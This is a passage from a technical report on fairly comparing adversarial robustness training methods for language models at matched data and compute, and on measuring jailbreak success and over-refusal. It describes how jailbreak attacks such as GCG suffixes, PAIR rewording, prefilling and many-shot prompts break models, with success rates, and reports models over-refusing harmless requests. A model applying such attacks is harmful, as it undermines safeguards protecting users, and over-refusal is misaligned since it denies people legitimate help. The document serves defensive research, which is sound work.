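This is the best data-matched comparison among the original papers, but the match is incomplete. R2D2 and CAT need harmful answers for their away loss, and Yu and colleagues supplied 5,000 that an uncensored model had written. Refusal training and ReFAT didn't use these, so they had the same prompts but fewer target answers. The group also used the default settings for R2D2 and CAT after finding that small changes often made them much worse. With R2D2's published pool of 180 cases and 500 updates, at most 504 of the 5,000 requests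 could have entered the run, about a tenth. CAT's default mix of seven benign examples to one harmful would use up 5,000 benign examples after only 714 harmful ones (own arithmetic). The paper doesn't say whether the group changed either setting, so the methods may not have trained on the same examples even though they had access to the same file. LAT isn't data-matched, because Yu and colleagues tested a finished Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released.

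Sheshadri and colleagues' own refusal baseline leads to a very different conclusion about Llama 3. Refusal training cut GCG's success rate from 19.7 to 3.9 percent, and their full method cut it to 0.9 percent, so refusal training achieved 84 percent of the full method's reduction. The share was the same against prefilling and 80 percent against GCG combined with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying (own arithmetic). Against PAIR, refusal training raised the success rate from 8.9 to 14.3 percent, while the full method lowered it to 3.3 percent.

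Two groups applied what they both called refusal training to Llama 3 8B as a baseline. Yu and colleagues found that it gave no gain in robustness against GCG, while Sheshadri and colleagues found a large gain. Yu and colleagues trained only towards refusals, while Sheshadri and colleagues also trained away from harmful answers. This away loss seems the most likely cause of the difference, since GCG works by raising the probability of a harmful opening and the away loss lowers it. However, the prompts, the benign loss and the judges also differed, and neither paper isolates the cause. An adversarial method's margin over refusal training therefore depends on how strong the refusal training is, and a comparison should use refusal training with both losses if the adversarial method uses both.

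### How many harmful prompts a method needs

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the number of harmful prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ instead, and Yu and colleagues varied how often and at which layers they removed the refusal direction. The available hints come from comparing runs that also differ in other ways.

Two groups' results for CAT on Mistral 7B come closest to a comparison of prompt-set sizes. Xhonneux and colleagues used about 1,250 prompts and reduced PAIR's success rate from 90 to 77.5 percent, which is 86 percent of the original rate. Yu and colleagues used a file of 5,000 prompts and reduced it from 69.7 to 45.7 percent, which is 66 percent of the original. Against GCG the smaller set did better, leaving 20 percent of the original rate compared with 31 percent for the larger set (own arithmetic). One would expect this pattern if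 more prompts help against reworded requests and the embedding attack accounts for most of the protection against token searches. But the two groups used different releases of Mistral, different judges and different test prompts, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Repeating prompts doesn't reliably substitute for adding new ones. In early experiments with ReFAT, Yu and colleagues found that one epoch gave the best robustness and that further epochs tended to overfit and raise the average ASR. CAPO, however, ran for 20 epochs and did well. This is probably because CAPO computes a fresh perturbation each time it sees a prompt, whereas ReFAT removes nearly the same direction each time, so its later epochs add little new.

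The examples used to define an attack also need variety. Some GCG prompts still jailbroke the Llama 3 model trained with ReFAT by steering it into Italian or colloquial English. Yu and colleagues attribute these failures to the narrow range of harmless instructions they used to estimate the refusal direction, and suggest a more varied set. Adding more English commands to that set would probably not have fixed the failures.

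A direct test would vary the number of distinct prompts while keeping the number of attacked inputs fixed. It could use nested subsets of one file, for instance 312, 1,250 and 5,000 prompts, and process 5,000 harmful examples in every run, so that the smallest subset repeats 16 times and the largest appears once. At CAT's settings each run takes about 190,000 passes, and all three take less than 2 percent of the passes of one R2D2 run at the lower estimate of 41 million (own arithmetic). Refusal training on the same subsets would show whether adversarial training needs fewer prompts than refusal training to reach a given robustness. If it does, that would be a strong argument for adversarial training wherever harmful prompts are hard to collect.

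### A default matching rule

For most comparisons, the best default is to match what goes into a method and let the method decide what to do with it:

1. Give every method the same file of harmful prompts, each with one refusal and one harmful answer, and the same pool of benign examples. Methods that ignore part of the file, as CAPO ignores benign data, may do so.
2. Match the number of harmful examples that reach a weight update, counting repeats, and use the same length limit.
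3. Set the ratio of benign to harmful examples separately for each method, with the same tuning budget, because a ratio that suits one loss can make another refuse everything.
4. Run the no-attack control for every adversarial method, with its own loss and its own tuned settings.
5. Report all five quantities as the run actually used them, including how many distinct prompts entered training.

The rule leaves attacked inputs unmatched by design. A shuffled replay can test whether attacks must be fresh, and random perturbations can test whether the attacks' direction matters. These controls each take about as much compute as refusal training, apart from the original run that supplies the saved attacks, so compute is a weak reason to omit them.

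Matching the number of updates will often conflict with matching compute, because the inner attack adds passes through the model to every update. At equal compute, refusal training could go through the prompts several more times, use more prompts or train on more benign data, and these choices could give different results. Researchers who change the number of examples to equalise compute should report which choice they made. They should also keep the training prompts separate from the test suite, because matching does not remove the error that overlap causes.

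## Setting equal compute budgets

A comparison at equal compute fixes the number of passes or FLOPs and lets the number of examples vary. It shows which method produces the most robust model for a given amount of GPU time.

### The procedure

1. Fix the counting rule before training anything. It should name the unit, the length limit and which weights the runs update, and say whether text generation and a frozen reference model count.
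2. Choose several budgets a constant factor apart, from below the smallest published run to near the largest.
3. Let each method divide its budget between inner steps, weight updates, benign data and new prompts from the shared files. A method may also stop early.
4. Give every method the same compute for tuning, and tune on prompts that are in neither the training set nor the test set.
5. Plot robustness and usefulness against compute for each method. This plot is the budget curve.

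The third step replaces the rule that every method should process the same number of harmful examples, but keeps the shared files of prompts, refusals, harmful answers and chat data.

### One budget: 552,960 passes

Xhonneux and colleagues count 552,960 passes in the published CAPO run. The table shows how much training the same number of passes allows under other methods. I calculated all figures except CAPO's 360 updates, and for the last column I assumed the roughly 1,150 harmful prompts that a CAPO epoch covers.

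| Method | Passes per update | Updates | Harmful examples processed | Rounds through the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPO, ten inner steps | 1,536 | 360 | 23,040 | 20 |
| CAPO, one inner step | 384 | 1,440 | 92,160 | 80 |
| Refusal training, 64 harmful examples, toward and away losses | 256 | 2,160 | 138,240 | 120 |
| Refusal training, 64 harmful examples, toward loss only | 128 | 4,320 | 276,480 | 240 |
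| Refusal training, 8 harmful and 56 benign examples | 144 | 3,840 | 30,720 | 27 |
| CAT, 8 harmful and 56 benign examples | 304 | 1,818 | 14,544 | 13 |
| R2D2, 32 attacked and 224 benign examples | 82,816 | 6 | 192 | 0.2 |

Refusal training gets six times as many updates as CAPO, but 120 rounds through the same 1,150 prompts would probably be a poor use of them. Without an attack, the model sees the same inputs in every round and may memorise them. Batches of only harmful prompts also push the model towards refusing everything, unless the loss prevents this, as CAPO's preference loss does. A fair test would let refusal training use its passes on more prompts or on benign data. With CAT's mix of seven benign examples to one harmful, the budget covers 30,720 harmful examples, or about six rounds through a file of 5,000 prompts (own arithmetic).

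The budget is too small for R2D2 as published. In six updates, R2D2 would attack 192 test cases, visiting each of the 180 places in its pool about once, with five GCG steps per visit. The result would provide almost no evidence about R2D2's merits.

R2D2 could use a smaller search. If each update attacks eight cases with one GCG step and 64 candidates each, and adds 56 benign examples, it takes 672 passes, and the budget allows 822 updates. Each place in the pool would then receive about 37 GCG steps over the run, compared with about 111 under the smallest reading of the published run (own arithmetic), and each step would search fewer candidates. Nobody has reported whether R2D2 still works with so small a search. A fair test at this budget has to try settings like these. Testing the published settings would take a much larger budget.

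These numbers depend on the counting rule. If every method trained all the weights instead of adapters, 360 ten-step CAPO updates would use as many FLOPs as 1,170 one-step updates or 1,560 refusal training updates at equal input length (own arithmetic). Updating the weights would then take a larger share of the compute, so skipping the attack would save less.

Budgeting by measured time disadvantages R2D2 even more. Xhonneux and colleagues timed one R2D2 update at 26 minutes, while the whole CAPO run took about 19, so a budget equal to CAPO's GPU time would not cover one R2D2 update (own arithmetic). Researchers therefore need to choose how to measure compute before they see the results, or they could pick the measure that favours their own method.

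### Choosing the range of budgets

The published runs range from 234,000 passes for CAT to perhaps 41 million for R2D2. Five budgets, each four times the previous one, cover this range. The table shows how many whole updates fit within each budget at the batch settings above (own arithmetic).

| Budget (passes) | CAPO, ten steps | CAPO, one step | CAT | Refusal training, 64 harmful | R2D2, 32 attacked |
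|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138,240 | 90 | 360 | 454 | 540 | 1 |
| 552,960 | 360 | 1,440 | 1,818 | 2,160 | 6 |
| 2,211,840 | 1,440 | 5,760 | 7,275 | 8,640 | 26 |
| 8,847,360 | 5,760 | 23,040 | 29,103 | 34,560 | 106 |
| 35,389,440 | 23,040 | 92,160 | 116,412 | 138,240 | 427 |

Only the largest budget brings R2D2 near its published 500 updates, and it gives CAPO 64 times its published schedule. The smallest budget therefore tests whether R2D2 can be made to work with little compute, while the largest tests whether the continuous methods can benefit from a lot.

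Each point on the curve needs its own run, planned for that budget. Checkpoints from a single run at the largest budget can't replace these shorter runs, because CAT and CAPO use a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually until the planned end of training. The learning rate is still high a quarter of the way through, so a checkpoint saved then differs from the final model of a run planned for that length.

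The R2D2 baseline of He and colleagues has a similar problem. Their schedule strengthened the attack over eight rounds, from 11 GCG iterations in the first to 32 in the last. They chose the number of rounds for each model based on the compute available, and ran five on Llama, four on Pythia and seven on Qwen. Llama's training therefore ended with attacks of 23 iterations and Pythia's with 20, so neither model trained against the strongest attacks in the schedule. It would have been better to compress the schedule into the four or five rounds available.

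Using a separate run for each of the five budgets takes 47 million passes per method, only a third more than the largest budget alone (own arithmetic).

### Equal tuning, with AlgoPerf as a model

Benchmarks for ordinary training algorithms already match both time and tuning. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a competition that measures how quickly an algorithm trains a model to a set quality on fixed hardware. Each task, called a workload, specifies a dataset, model, loss, quality target and time limit. For example, the version in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) requires a ResNet-50 image classifier to reach an error rate of 22.6 percent on ImageNet within 49,918 seconds, or about 14 hours.

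AlgoPerf also requires entrants to fit their tuning within a stated allowance. They can tune with limited parallel resources or submit an algorithm that tunes itself during a single run. As *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) describes, the competition gave self-tuning entries three times the normal time limit because they might need longer to reach the target. The 2026 benchmark allows them 1.5 times the normal limit.

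The same idea works for robustness training. When all the trial runs have the same budget, equal numbers of trials mean equal tuning compute. Ten trials at each of the five budgets would take 471 million passes per method, more than most groups could run. A smaller plan, with ten trials at each of the three smallest budgets and one run at each of the other two, takes 73 million (own arithmetic). This suits CAPO but would waste R2D2's trials, because R2D2 barely trains the model at those small budgets. It would be fairer to give each method the 73 million passes and let its developers decide which budgets to tune at.

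Developers should also publish the range of settings they will search before they begin. The 2023 AlgoPerf paper found that successful algorithms need search ranges tailored to the number of trials. This matters for CAT, which has $\epsilon$, the inner step size, and five loss weights and cut-offs that Xhonneux and colleagues call important. Refusal training has fewer settings, so ten trials cover its range more thoroughly, and the comparison should preserve this advantage.

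AlgoPerf combines results across workloads with performance profiles, which *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) explains. If $t_{s,w}$ is the time that algorithm $s$ needs on workload $w$, the profile is

$$\rho_s(\tau) = \frac{1}{|W|}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{\,w\in W : t_{s,w} \le \tau \min_{s'} t_{s',w}\bigr\}\Bigr|$$

A performance profile gives the share of workloads on which an algorithm takes at most $\tau$ times as long as the fastest one. For robustness training, a workload could be a starting model with a set of harmful prompts, and the time $t$ could be the compute a method needs to reach a target attack success rate (ASR) without exceeding a limit on over-refusal. On a budget curve, $t$ is the budget at which the curve first crosses the target.

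Two weaknesses carry over. The score depends on which algorithms are in the comparison, so adding one very fast method changes the profiles of all the others. A target is useful only if enough methods reach it. With a target of 5 percent ASR against PAIR, CAT would have failed on four of the five models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained with it. The full curve still describes a method that misses the target, so papers should publish it along with any score.

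### Stronger attacks or more updates

Within a fixed budget, a trainer can search longer for each attack or update the weights more often. With a continuous attack of $K$ inner steps, each harmful example takes $4+2K$ passes. Cutting the steps from ten to five allows 1.7 times as many updates, and cutting them from ten to one allows four times as many. Removing the attack altogether allows only another 1.5 times as many (own arithmetic), so a one-step attack already achieves most of the available saving.

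Xhonneux and colleagues tested one-step CAPO on Gemma 2B, making the single step as large as the bound $\epsilon$ and leaving every other setting unchanged. GCG's success rate against the starting model was 70 percent. One-step training lowered it by 62.5 points, and ten-step training lowered it by 52.5. The one-step model lost 0.6 to 2 points more than the ten-step model on the three multiple-choice benchmarks.

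The 10-point difference in GCG success is four of the 40 test prompts, which chance could easily produce, so the two versions seem about equally robust against GCG. Since both runs made 360 updates, the one-step run took a quarter of the passes, which shows that a weaker attack can save compute. The test doesn't show whether a one-step run with 1,440 updates would be more robust or would lower benchmark scores further. A matched test would also include three inner steps with 864 updates (own arithmetic), in case the best choice lies in between. It should add attacks other than GCG, which Xhonneux and colleagues left out of this test because of the compute involved.

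He and colleagues reduced the compute per step, rather than the number of steps, by running the inner attack on their pruned copy of the model. On Pythia 1.4B, removing 25 percent of the feed-forward neurons cut the FLOPs per training step to 0.804 times the original. GCG's success rate on film reviews rose from 0.26 to 0.33, a difference of seven out of 100 test examples that could be chance. With 50 percent removed, the success rate rose to 0.89 on film reviews and 0.76 on spam, so pruning works up to a point, after which robustness drops sharply.

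At equal compute, the saving would allow 24 percent more training steps, which might recover the lost robustness. A simpler alternative is to run fewer inner attack steps on the full model. By He and colleagues' FLOP formula, six inner steps on the full model take 0.79 times the FLOPs of eight, about the same as eight steps on the pruned copy (own arithmetic). He and colleagues don't report a six-step run on the full model, so it's unclear whether pruning is better than taking fewer steps.

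A third option is to vary the attack over the run, as Howe and colleagues did by raising GCG's iterations from round to round. Over eight rounds, their schedule takes 38 percent fewer iterations, by my calculation, than running the final round's 64 iterations in every round. The early rounds can use fewer iterations because even a short attack fools the model at that stage.

### Earlier savings for image classifiers

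Researchers on image classifiers faced the same choice several years earlier. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi et al., 2019) uses one backward pass for both the weight update and the attack. It repeats each batch several times, improving the perturbation with every repeat. In 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter argued in *Fast Is Better than Free* that a single attack step works about as well as many if it starts from a random point. They also described a failure in which a model trained with one-step attacks suddenly loses its resistance to attacks with more steps but still resists the one-step attack.

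Both ideas could apply to language models. A "free" version of CAPO could take the attack's gradient from the backward pass on the harmful answer, which the trainer computes anyway. Each harmful example would then need only the four passes of refusal training, and 552,960 passes would allow 2,160 attacked updates (own arithmetic). Xhonneux and colleagues suggest borrowing from the one-step work on images but did not try it. Anyone who tries it should also test the model with a ten-step embedding attack, which would expose the sudden failure with far less compute than GCG.

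In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling laws to adversarially trained image classifiers and found that extra FLOPs brought smaller gains than in standard training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, accuracy under attack had risen from 44 to 71 percent in about six years, and the best models were often very large ones that industrial labs had trained with large budgets. Some of the best techniques were also hard to reproduce exactly, so the robustness measured at a given compute budget may depend on small details of the training setup.

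### How robustness grows with training compute

Howe and colleagues have come closest to publishing budget curves for language models. They trained Pythia classifiers of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 classifiers of up to 7 billion on GCG attacks in rounds, and tested a checkpoint after each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. More rounds brought the rate below 5 percent for models of every size.

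Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness but more FLOPs, because each pass through a larger model takes more compute. So at equal FLOPs, the smaller classifier is more robust. Developers usually can't choose a smaller model for this reason, because the choice depends on what else the model must do. Budget curves should therefore compare methods on the same starting model.

Howe and colleagues planned 8 rounds for models of a billion parameters and scaled the number inversely with size to equalise compute, but they also set a minimum of 5 rounds and a maximum of 60, so compute was not equal across all sizes. Strict matching would have given the 12-billion model less than one round and the 14-million model about 571. The largest model received about 7.5 times the compute it would have had under strict matching, and the smallest about a tenth (own arithmetic).

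The attack schedule also differed between model sizes. Under the paper's formula, the attack reaches 64 iterations in each model's last round. The largest model's last round is round five, when the attack on the smallest model uses only about 13 iterations (own calculation). Part of the larger models' advantage per round may therefore come from stronger attacks.

For Pythia on the spam task, adversarial training with 0.001 percent of the compute used for pretraining cut the success rate of one fixed-strength attack from 50 percent to under 10 percent. If every input reached CAPO's length limit, the CAPO run of 552,960 passes would use about 0.008 percent of the pretraining compute of a Pythia model of the same size (own calculation). The tasks are too different to predict one result from the other, but CAPO's budget would fall within the range where Howe and colleagues saw robustness rise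 quickly.

Robustness kept growing with training compute, but each time the defender doubled their compute, an attacker could maintain a 2 percent success rate by less than doubling theirs. This advantage was smaller against larger models, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. *Risk Under Pressure* makes a related case for measuring the attacker's effort in FLOPs.

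Training on GCG suffixes also protected against BEAST, a weaker suffix attack, and this protection was still improving when training ended. The same training gave no reliable protection when the attacker put the string at the start of the prompt. Each method therefore needs more than one budget curve, because the curve can fall steadily for one attack and stay flat for another.

All these curves come from token-search training on classifiers. Howe and colleagues note that latent-space attacks take less compute and might shift the balance towards defenders, but they did not test this.

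### Methods that need scale and methods that saturate

Equal compute can disadvantage methods that work well only at scale. R2D2 may be one of them, because the attacks in its pool become strong only after many visits, and a small budget ends the run before then. A single comparison at 552,960 passes would be unfair to R2D2, but a curve over several budgets would be much less unfair.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that at 552,960 passes method A has an ASR of 10 percent and method B has 40 percent. B's ASR halves with every fourfold increase in budget, and A's with every sixteenfold increase. At 35 million passes, the largest budget in the table above, A is still ahead, with 3.5 percent against 5. The methods tie at 2.5 percent at 142 million passes, and B is better beyond that (own arithmetic). An experimenter who stopped at 35 million passes would not see B overtake A, but B's steeper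 curve would be a good reason to try a larger budget. The projected crossing point would be only a guess, since either method's rate of improvement could change.

The objection is strongest when even the largest budget researchers can test is too small for the scalable method to pull ahead. They can then conclude only that the method loses at every budget tested. A developer limited to those budgets needs to know that, but a large lab would have to test larger ones before ruling the method out.

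The opposite objection is that methods with low compute saturate, so giving them R2D2's budget wastes compute. At 41 million passes, CAPO would go through its prompts about 1,500 times (own arithmetic). Nothing suggests that this would help, and extra epochs tended to make ReFAT less robust. The procedure therefore lets a method stop early, and its curve then stays flat at the best result it found within the budget. That level is useful because a developer with enough GPUs may prefer R2D2 if it needs 60 times the compute but reaches a lower ASR than CAPO ever does.

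A curve can also be flat because of how robustness is measured. After ten-step CAPO, Phi-3 answered none of the 40 test requests under GCG, PAIR or AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks, so more training could not have lowered the measured rate. But zero successes in 40 attempts are consistent with a true rate of up to about 7 percent (own arithmetic, at 95 percent confidence). The same model still failed on 17.5 percent of requests when the attacker first filled the prompt with 64 examples of compliance. Measuring any benefit from a larger budget would therefore require an attack like that one or a larger test set.

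Other limits come from the training setup. He and colleagues varied the rank, or size, of the correction that their method trains on Llama 3.1 8B. GCG succeeded 94 percent of the time at rank 4 and 15 percent at rank 64, although the larger correction was still only 0.0066 percent of the model's parameters and added almost nothing to the compute. A budget curve at rank 4 would probably look saturated whatever the number of updates. Before concluding that a method has reached its limit, researchers should increase the number of trainable weights and distinct prompts and check whether the curve starts to fall again.

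## Measuring robustness and usefulness at each budget

Every trained model on a budget curve needs a robustness score, which depends on the test as well as the training. Four choices in the test can reverse the ranking of two methods that used the same compute: which attacks to run, how much effort to put into each, how to count refusals of harmless requests, and how many prompts to use.

### Attacks unlike the training attack

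R2D2 trains on GCG suffixes, so a GCG test makes it look more robust than it is. In tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, GCG never broke the published R2D2 model, but PAIR, which rewords requests, broke it on 60 percent of prompts according to the results table, although the paper's text says 40. When Zephyr was trained with a continuous attack, GCG broke it on 5 percent of prompts and PAIR on 10 percent. Which of the two models looks more robust therefore depends on the attack used.

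Training on jailbreaks written in ordinary language can have the opposite effect. *Risk Under Pressure* compares the chat model Qwen3-4B with a version that its developers had trained further to refuse these jailbreaks. Within ten attempts per request, PAIR's success rate fell from 98 to 75 percent, but GCG's rose from 36 to 67 percent.

A test attack can also differ only slightly from the training attack. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on inputs ending in GCG strings, then tested them with the string placed 90 percent of the way through the input. Larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving.

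Testing with embedding attacks favors CAT and CAPO. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest using these attacks to save compute in evaluation, because the loss under an embedding attack correlated with the loss under GCG ($r = 0.99$). The reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of four models (own arithmetic), and all the models in that plot were Gemma models trained with CAPO. The correlation may therefore help with tuning CAPO, but it doesn't show that an embedding attack would rank CAPO fairly against R2D2.

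A test suite should include at least a token search, an attack that rewrites requests, a set of fixed templates, and a long prompt full of examples of compliance. Each attack needs its own curve across budgets. The share of requests for which at least one attack succeeds is also worth reporting, since a real attacker can choose which attack to use.

A fair comparison uses the same version of each attack on every model. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable setups. GCG's success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent depending on the prompt format, the filter on allowed tokens and the numerical precision, and fell to 47 percent without a system message. Lowering only the precision, to 8 bits, reduced it from 77 to 71 percent. A difference of that size between two defences could come entirely from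 testing one at lower precision.

### Equal numbers of attempts

Success rates also rise when the attacker tries more often. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity, and that many published pairs don't. In one study that they examine, an attack called Generation Exploitation reached 89 percent against a Llama 2 chat model and GCG reached 31 percent. The first figure counted a request as broken if the best of 392 sampled replies was harmful, while the second used a single reply per request. If a request has a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful reply on each try, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is

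$$1-(1-0.01)^{392} \approx 0.98$$

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B chat 50 times each, with no jailbreak and very random sampling. Of these requests, 83 percent got at least one reply that was judged harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88 percent on the same model, with a different judge.

Extra attempts raise some models' failure rates more than others'. Suppose one defended model always fails on 5 percent of requests and never on the rest, and another has a 2 percent chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the request. With one attempt per request, the second model fails less often, at 2 percent compared with 5 percent. With 50 attempts per request, the second fails at least once on 64 percent of requests, while the first still fails on 5 percent (own arithmetic).

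Data from Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, show a similar contrast between real models. They sent 100 plain harmful requests to six models under several limits on the number of queries:

| Queries allowed per request | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 4% | 7% |
| 15 | 83% | 7% | 7% |
| 36 | 94% | 9% | 8% |
| 80 | 98% | 9% | 11% |

Luo and Han give every attack of the same type the same number of queries, so an attack with more variants repeats each one fewer times. The same rule suits a comparison of training methods, with the sampling temperature also fixed. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend choosing the attempt budgets before the test and reporting results at each one.

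### Attack compute in FLOPs

One GCG step runs the model over a hundred times and one template attempt runs it once, so *Risk Under Pressure* counts an attack's FLOPs as well as its queries. An attacker gets up to ten steps per request. After each step a judge model checks the reply, and the attack stops if it has succeeded. The count includes the target's passes, the judge's passes and those of any model that writes the prompts. Plotting the success rate $R$ against the average compute per request $\bar C$ gives a risk-compute curve, which two numbers summarise:

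$$C_{@0.5} = \min_\lambda\bigl\{\bar C(\lambda) : R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\bigr\}, \qquad \mathrm{AE} = \frac{1}{\bar C_{\max}}\int R\,d\bar C$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of steps allowed. $C_{@0.5}$ is the compute an attack needs to reach 50 percent risk. It is higher for a more robust model and infinite if the attack never reaches 50 percent. Average efficiency (AE) is lower for a more robust model. The formula defines AE as the average height of the curve, which is between 0 and 1, but the published values are in risk per trillion FLOPs, so they were apparently also divided by compute.

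AE is useful when attacks don't reach the 50 percent threshold. Against one of the models in the next table, neither GCG nor PAIR reached it, so both have infinite $C_{@0.5}$. PAIR's AE was seven times GCG's, which makes PAIR the more dangerous attack when the attacker has little compute.

The experiments covered ten models, 200 HarmBench behaviours, ten random seeds and three attacks: GCG, PAIR and a set of eight fixed templates. Four of the models were checkpoints of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers published one after each stage of training. SFT is supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, DPO trains on preferences between answers, and RLVR is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Compute to 50 percent risk is given in trillions of FLOPs per request, and success rates are measured after ten steps.

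| Stage | GCG: compute | GCG: success | PAIR: compute | PAIR: success | Templates: compute | Templates: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3 | 100% | 11.2 | 100% | 9.2 | 100% |
| SFT | Never reached | 31% | Never reached | 42% | 52.4 | 50% |
| DPO | 521.2 | 52% | 79.9 | 75% | 40.9 | 67% |
| RLVR | 503.6 | 54% | 72.4 | 79% | 25.7 | 90% |

The model was most robust after SFT, and the later stages made it easier to break. The paper attributes this to preference data with few adversarial examples and to rewards that can override careful refusals. In a comparison of robustness training, a method's results can therefore depend heavily on the checkpoint it starts from. None of the ten models was trained with R2D2, CAT, CAPO or LAT, so these measures have not yet been used to rank those methods.

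"Never reached" means not reached within ten steps. Ten GCG steps at the paper's settings score 1,280 candidates, 0.5 percent of the 256,000 in a standard GCG attack (own arithmetic). The measure also favors larger models, because each pass through them takes more compute. Breaking the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with GCG took 20 times as much compute as breaking the 0.5-billion version, but most of that increase is because each pass takes about 14 times as many FLOPs (own arithmetic).

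The absolute values need checking too. With the paper's formula and average text lengths, one template attempt on an 8-billion-parameter model takes 32 to 40 trillion FLOPs, mostly for the judge (own arithmetic). The table lists 9.2 trillion for the base model, which is less than a single attempt would take.

### Attack and training compute on one scale

FLOPs measure the attacker's and the developer's compute in the same unit. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the CAPO run of 552,960 passes, with adapters and 128-token inputs, takes about 1.1 million trillion FLOPs. A standard 500-step GCG attack on 100-token inputs takes about 0.41 million trillion. By this report's own arithmetic, which assumes no prefix caching, attacking three requests therefore takes slightly more compute than the whole training run.

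A developer can use this to ask when a defence repays its compute. If training takes $C_{\text{train}}$ and raises the compute to 50 percent risk by $\Delta C$ per request, attackers collectively spend more extra compute than the developer did after

$$n = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{\Delta C}$$

requests. If the CAPO run raised the compute by 2,500 trillion FLOPs, about as much as ten GCG steps at the settings in *Risk Under Pressure*, $n$ would be about 450 (own arithmetic). The formula assumes that attackers pay in full for every request, which they can avoid. When *Risk Under Pressure* reused GCG suffixes from a model with 0.5 billion parameters against Qwen3-8B, they worked on 15 percent of requests, at a fraction of the compute of a direct attack.

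Howe and colleagues use a different common scale, dividing both the attacker's and the developer's FLOPs by the FLOPs used to pretrain the model. This lets them put models of very different sizes on one plot. When all methods start from the same model, the division doesn't affect the comparison, and raw FLOPs are easier to check.

Both sides must count backward passes by the same rule. *Risk Under Pressure* counts a backward pass as two forward passes, while He and colleagues count it as only one when the gradient is for a perturbation. An embedding attack takes 50 percent more FLOPs per step under the first rule than under the second. GCG's total barely changes, because nearly all of it comes from scoring candidates (own arithmetic).

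### Usefulness at equal robustness

Every attack has a success rate of zero against a model that refuses everything. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys judged attacks by success rate alone.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested for over-refusal with 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, like the harmful prompts in HarmBench. The requests included "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake" and "Tell me how to kill a linux process". They formatted the requests with each model's chat template, the markers that show a model where the user's message begins and ends, and counted refusals by hand. The R2D2 model answered 42.5 percent of the requests, and the continuously trained Zephyr model answered 99 percent.

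The second number can't be exact, because with 40 requests the nearest possible scores are 97.5 and 100 percent. The table also labels that Zephyr model as a CAPO model, but the paper's text and list of settings describe it as a CAT model. Neither mistake affects the comparison with R2D2, which answered only 17 requests.

Standard benchmarks missed this difference, because most run without the chat template. In that mode the R2D2 model scored 61.7 percent on MMLU, more than the original Zephyr. ARC can't register a refusal at all, since it compares the probabilities of given answers. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions through the chat template, refusals appeared in models that had seemed unharmed:

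| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU score, no template | MMLU questions refused, with template | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, before training | 100% | 60.3 | 0 | 7.28 |
| Zephyr, continuous attack | 99% | 56.7 | 217 | 5.51 |
| R2D2 | 42.5% | 61.7 | 308 | 5.74 |
| Mistral, before training | 100% | 54.3 | 0 | 6.74 |
| Mistral, CAT | 100% | 50.7 | 20 | 5.81 |
| Phi-3, before training | 97.5% | 69.4 | 0 | 8.14 |
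| Phi-3, CAT | 65% | 67.3 | 20 | 7.39 |
| Phi-3, CAPO | 90% | 67.2 | 2 | 7.53 |

The R2D2 and continuously trained Zephyr models score similarly on MT-Bench, which rates open-ended answers out of ten and does use the template. On MMLU they refused 5.4 and 3.8 percent of questions respectively (own arithmetic), a much smaller gap than on the harmless commands. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote those commands to expose a weakness they had already noticed in R2D2, so R2D2 would probably refuse ordinary users less often than it refused the commands. Continuous training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, as CAT did with Phi-3.

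Experimenters should therefore compare methods at equal helpfulness. At each training budget, they can set a floor, such as answering 95 percent of harmless requests with the chat template on, and then compare the most robust model that meets it from each method. Similarly, Luo and Han first discard defences that lower the quality of ordinary answers too much, then compare success rates.

The usefulness floor matters because one method can produce very different models. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven Gemma models with CAPO, varying $\epsilon$ and $\beta$, and the results ranged from robust models with no usefulness to models less robust than the original. Comparing methods at several floors, such as 90, 95 and 99 percent, shows whether their ranking depends on the floor.

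The test for the floor needs more than 40 harmless requests. Phi-3 after CAPO answered 36 of 40, so its true rate could be from 77 to 96 percent (own arithmetic), and we can't tell whether it meets a floor of 95 percent. A larger test is practical because each harmless request needs only one reply. Beyer and colleagues point to CoCoNot, a public set with 1,306 suitable requests. With that many, the margin of error around a rate of 95 percent is about 1.2 points (own arithmetic).

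### How many prompts a comparison needs

Beyer and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind CAT, name its 40-prompt test, in which one prompt is worth 2.5 points, as an example of too small a sample. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ prompts, the Wilson interval gives the range of true rates compatible with it:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

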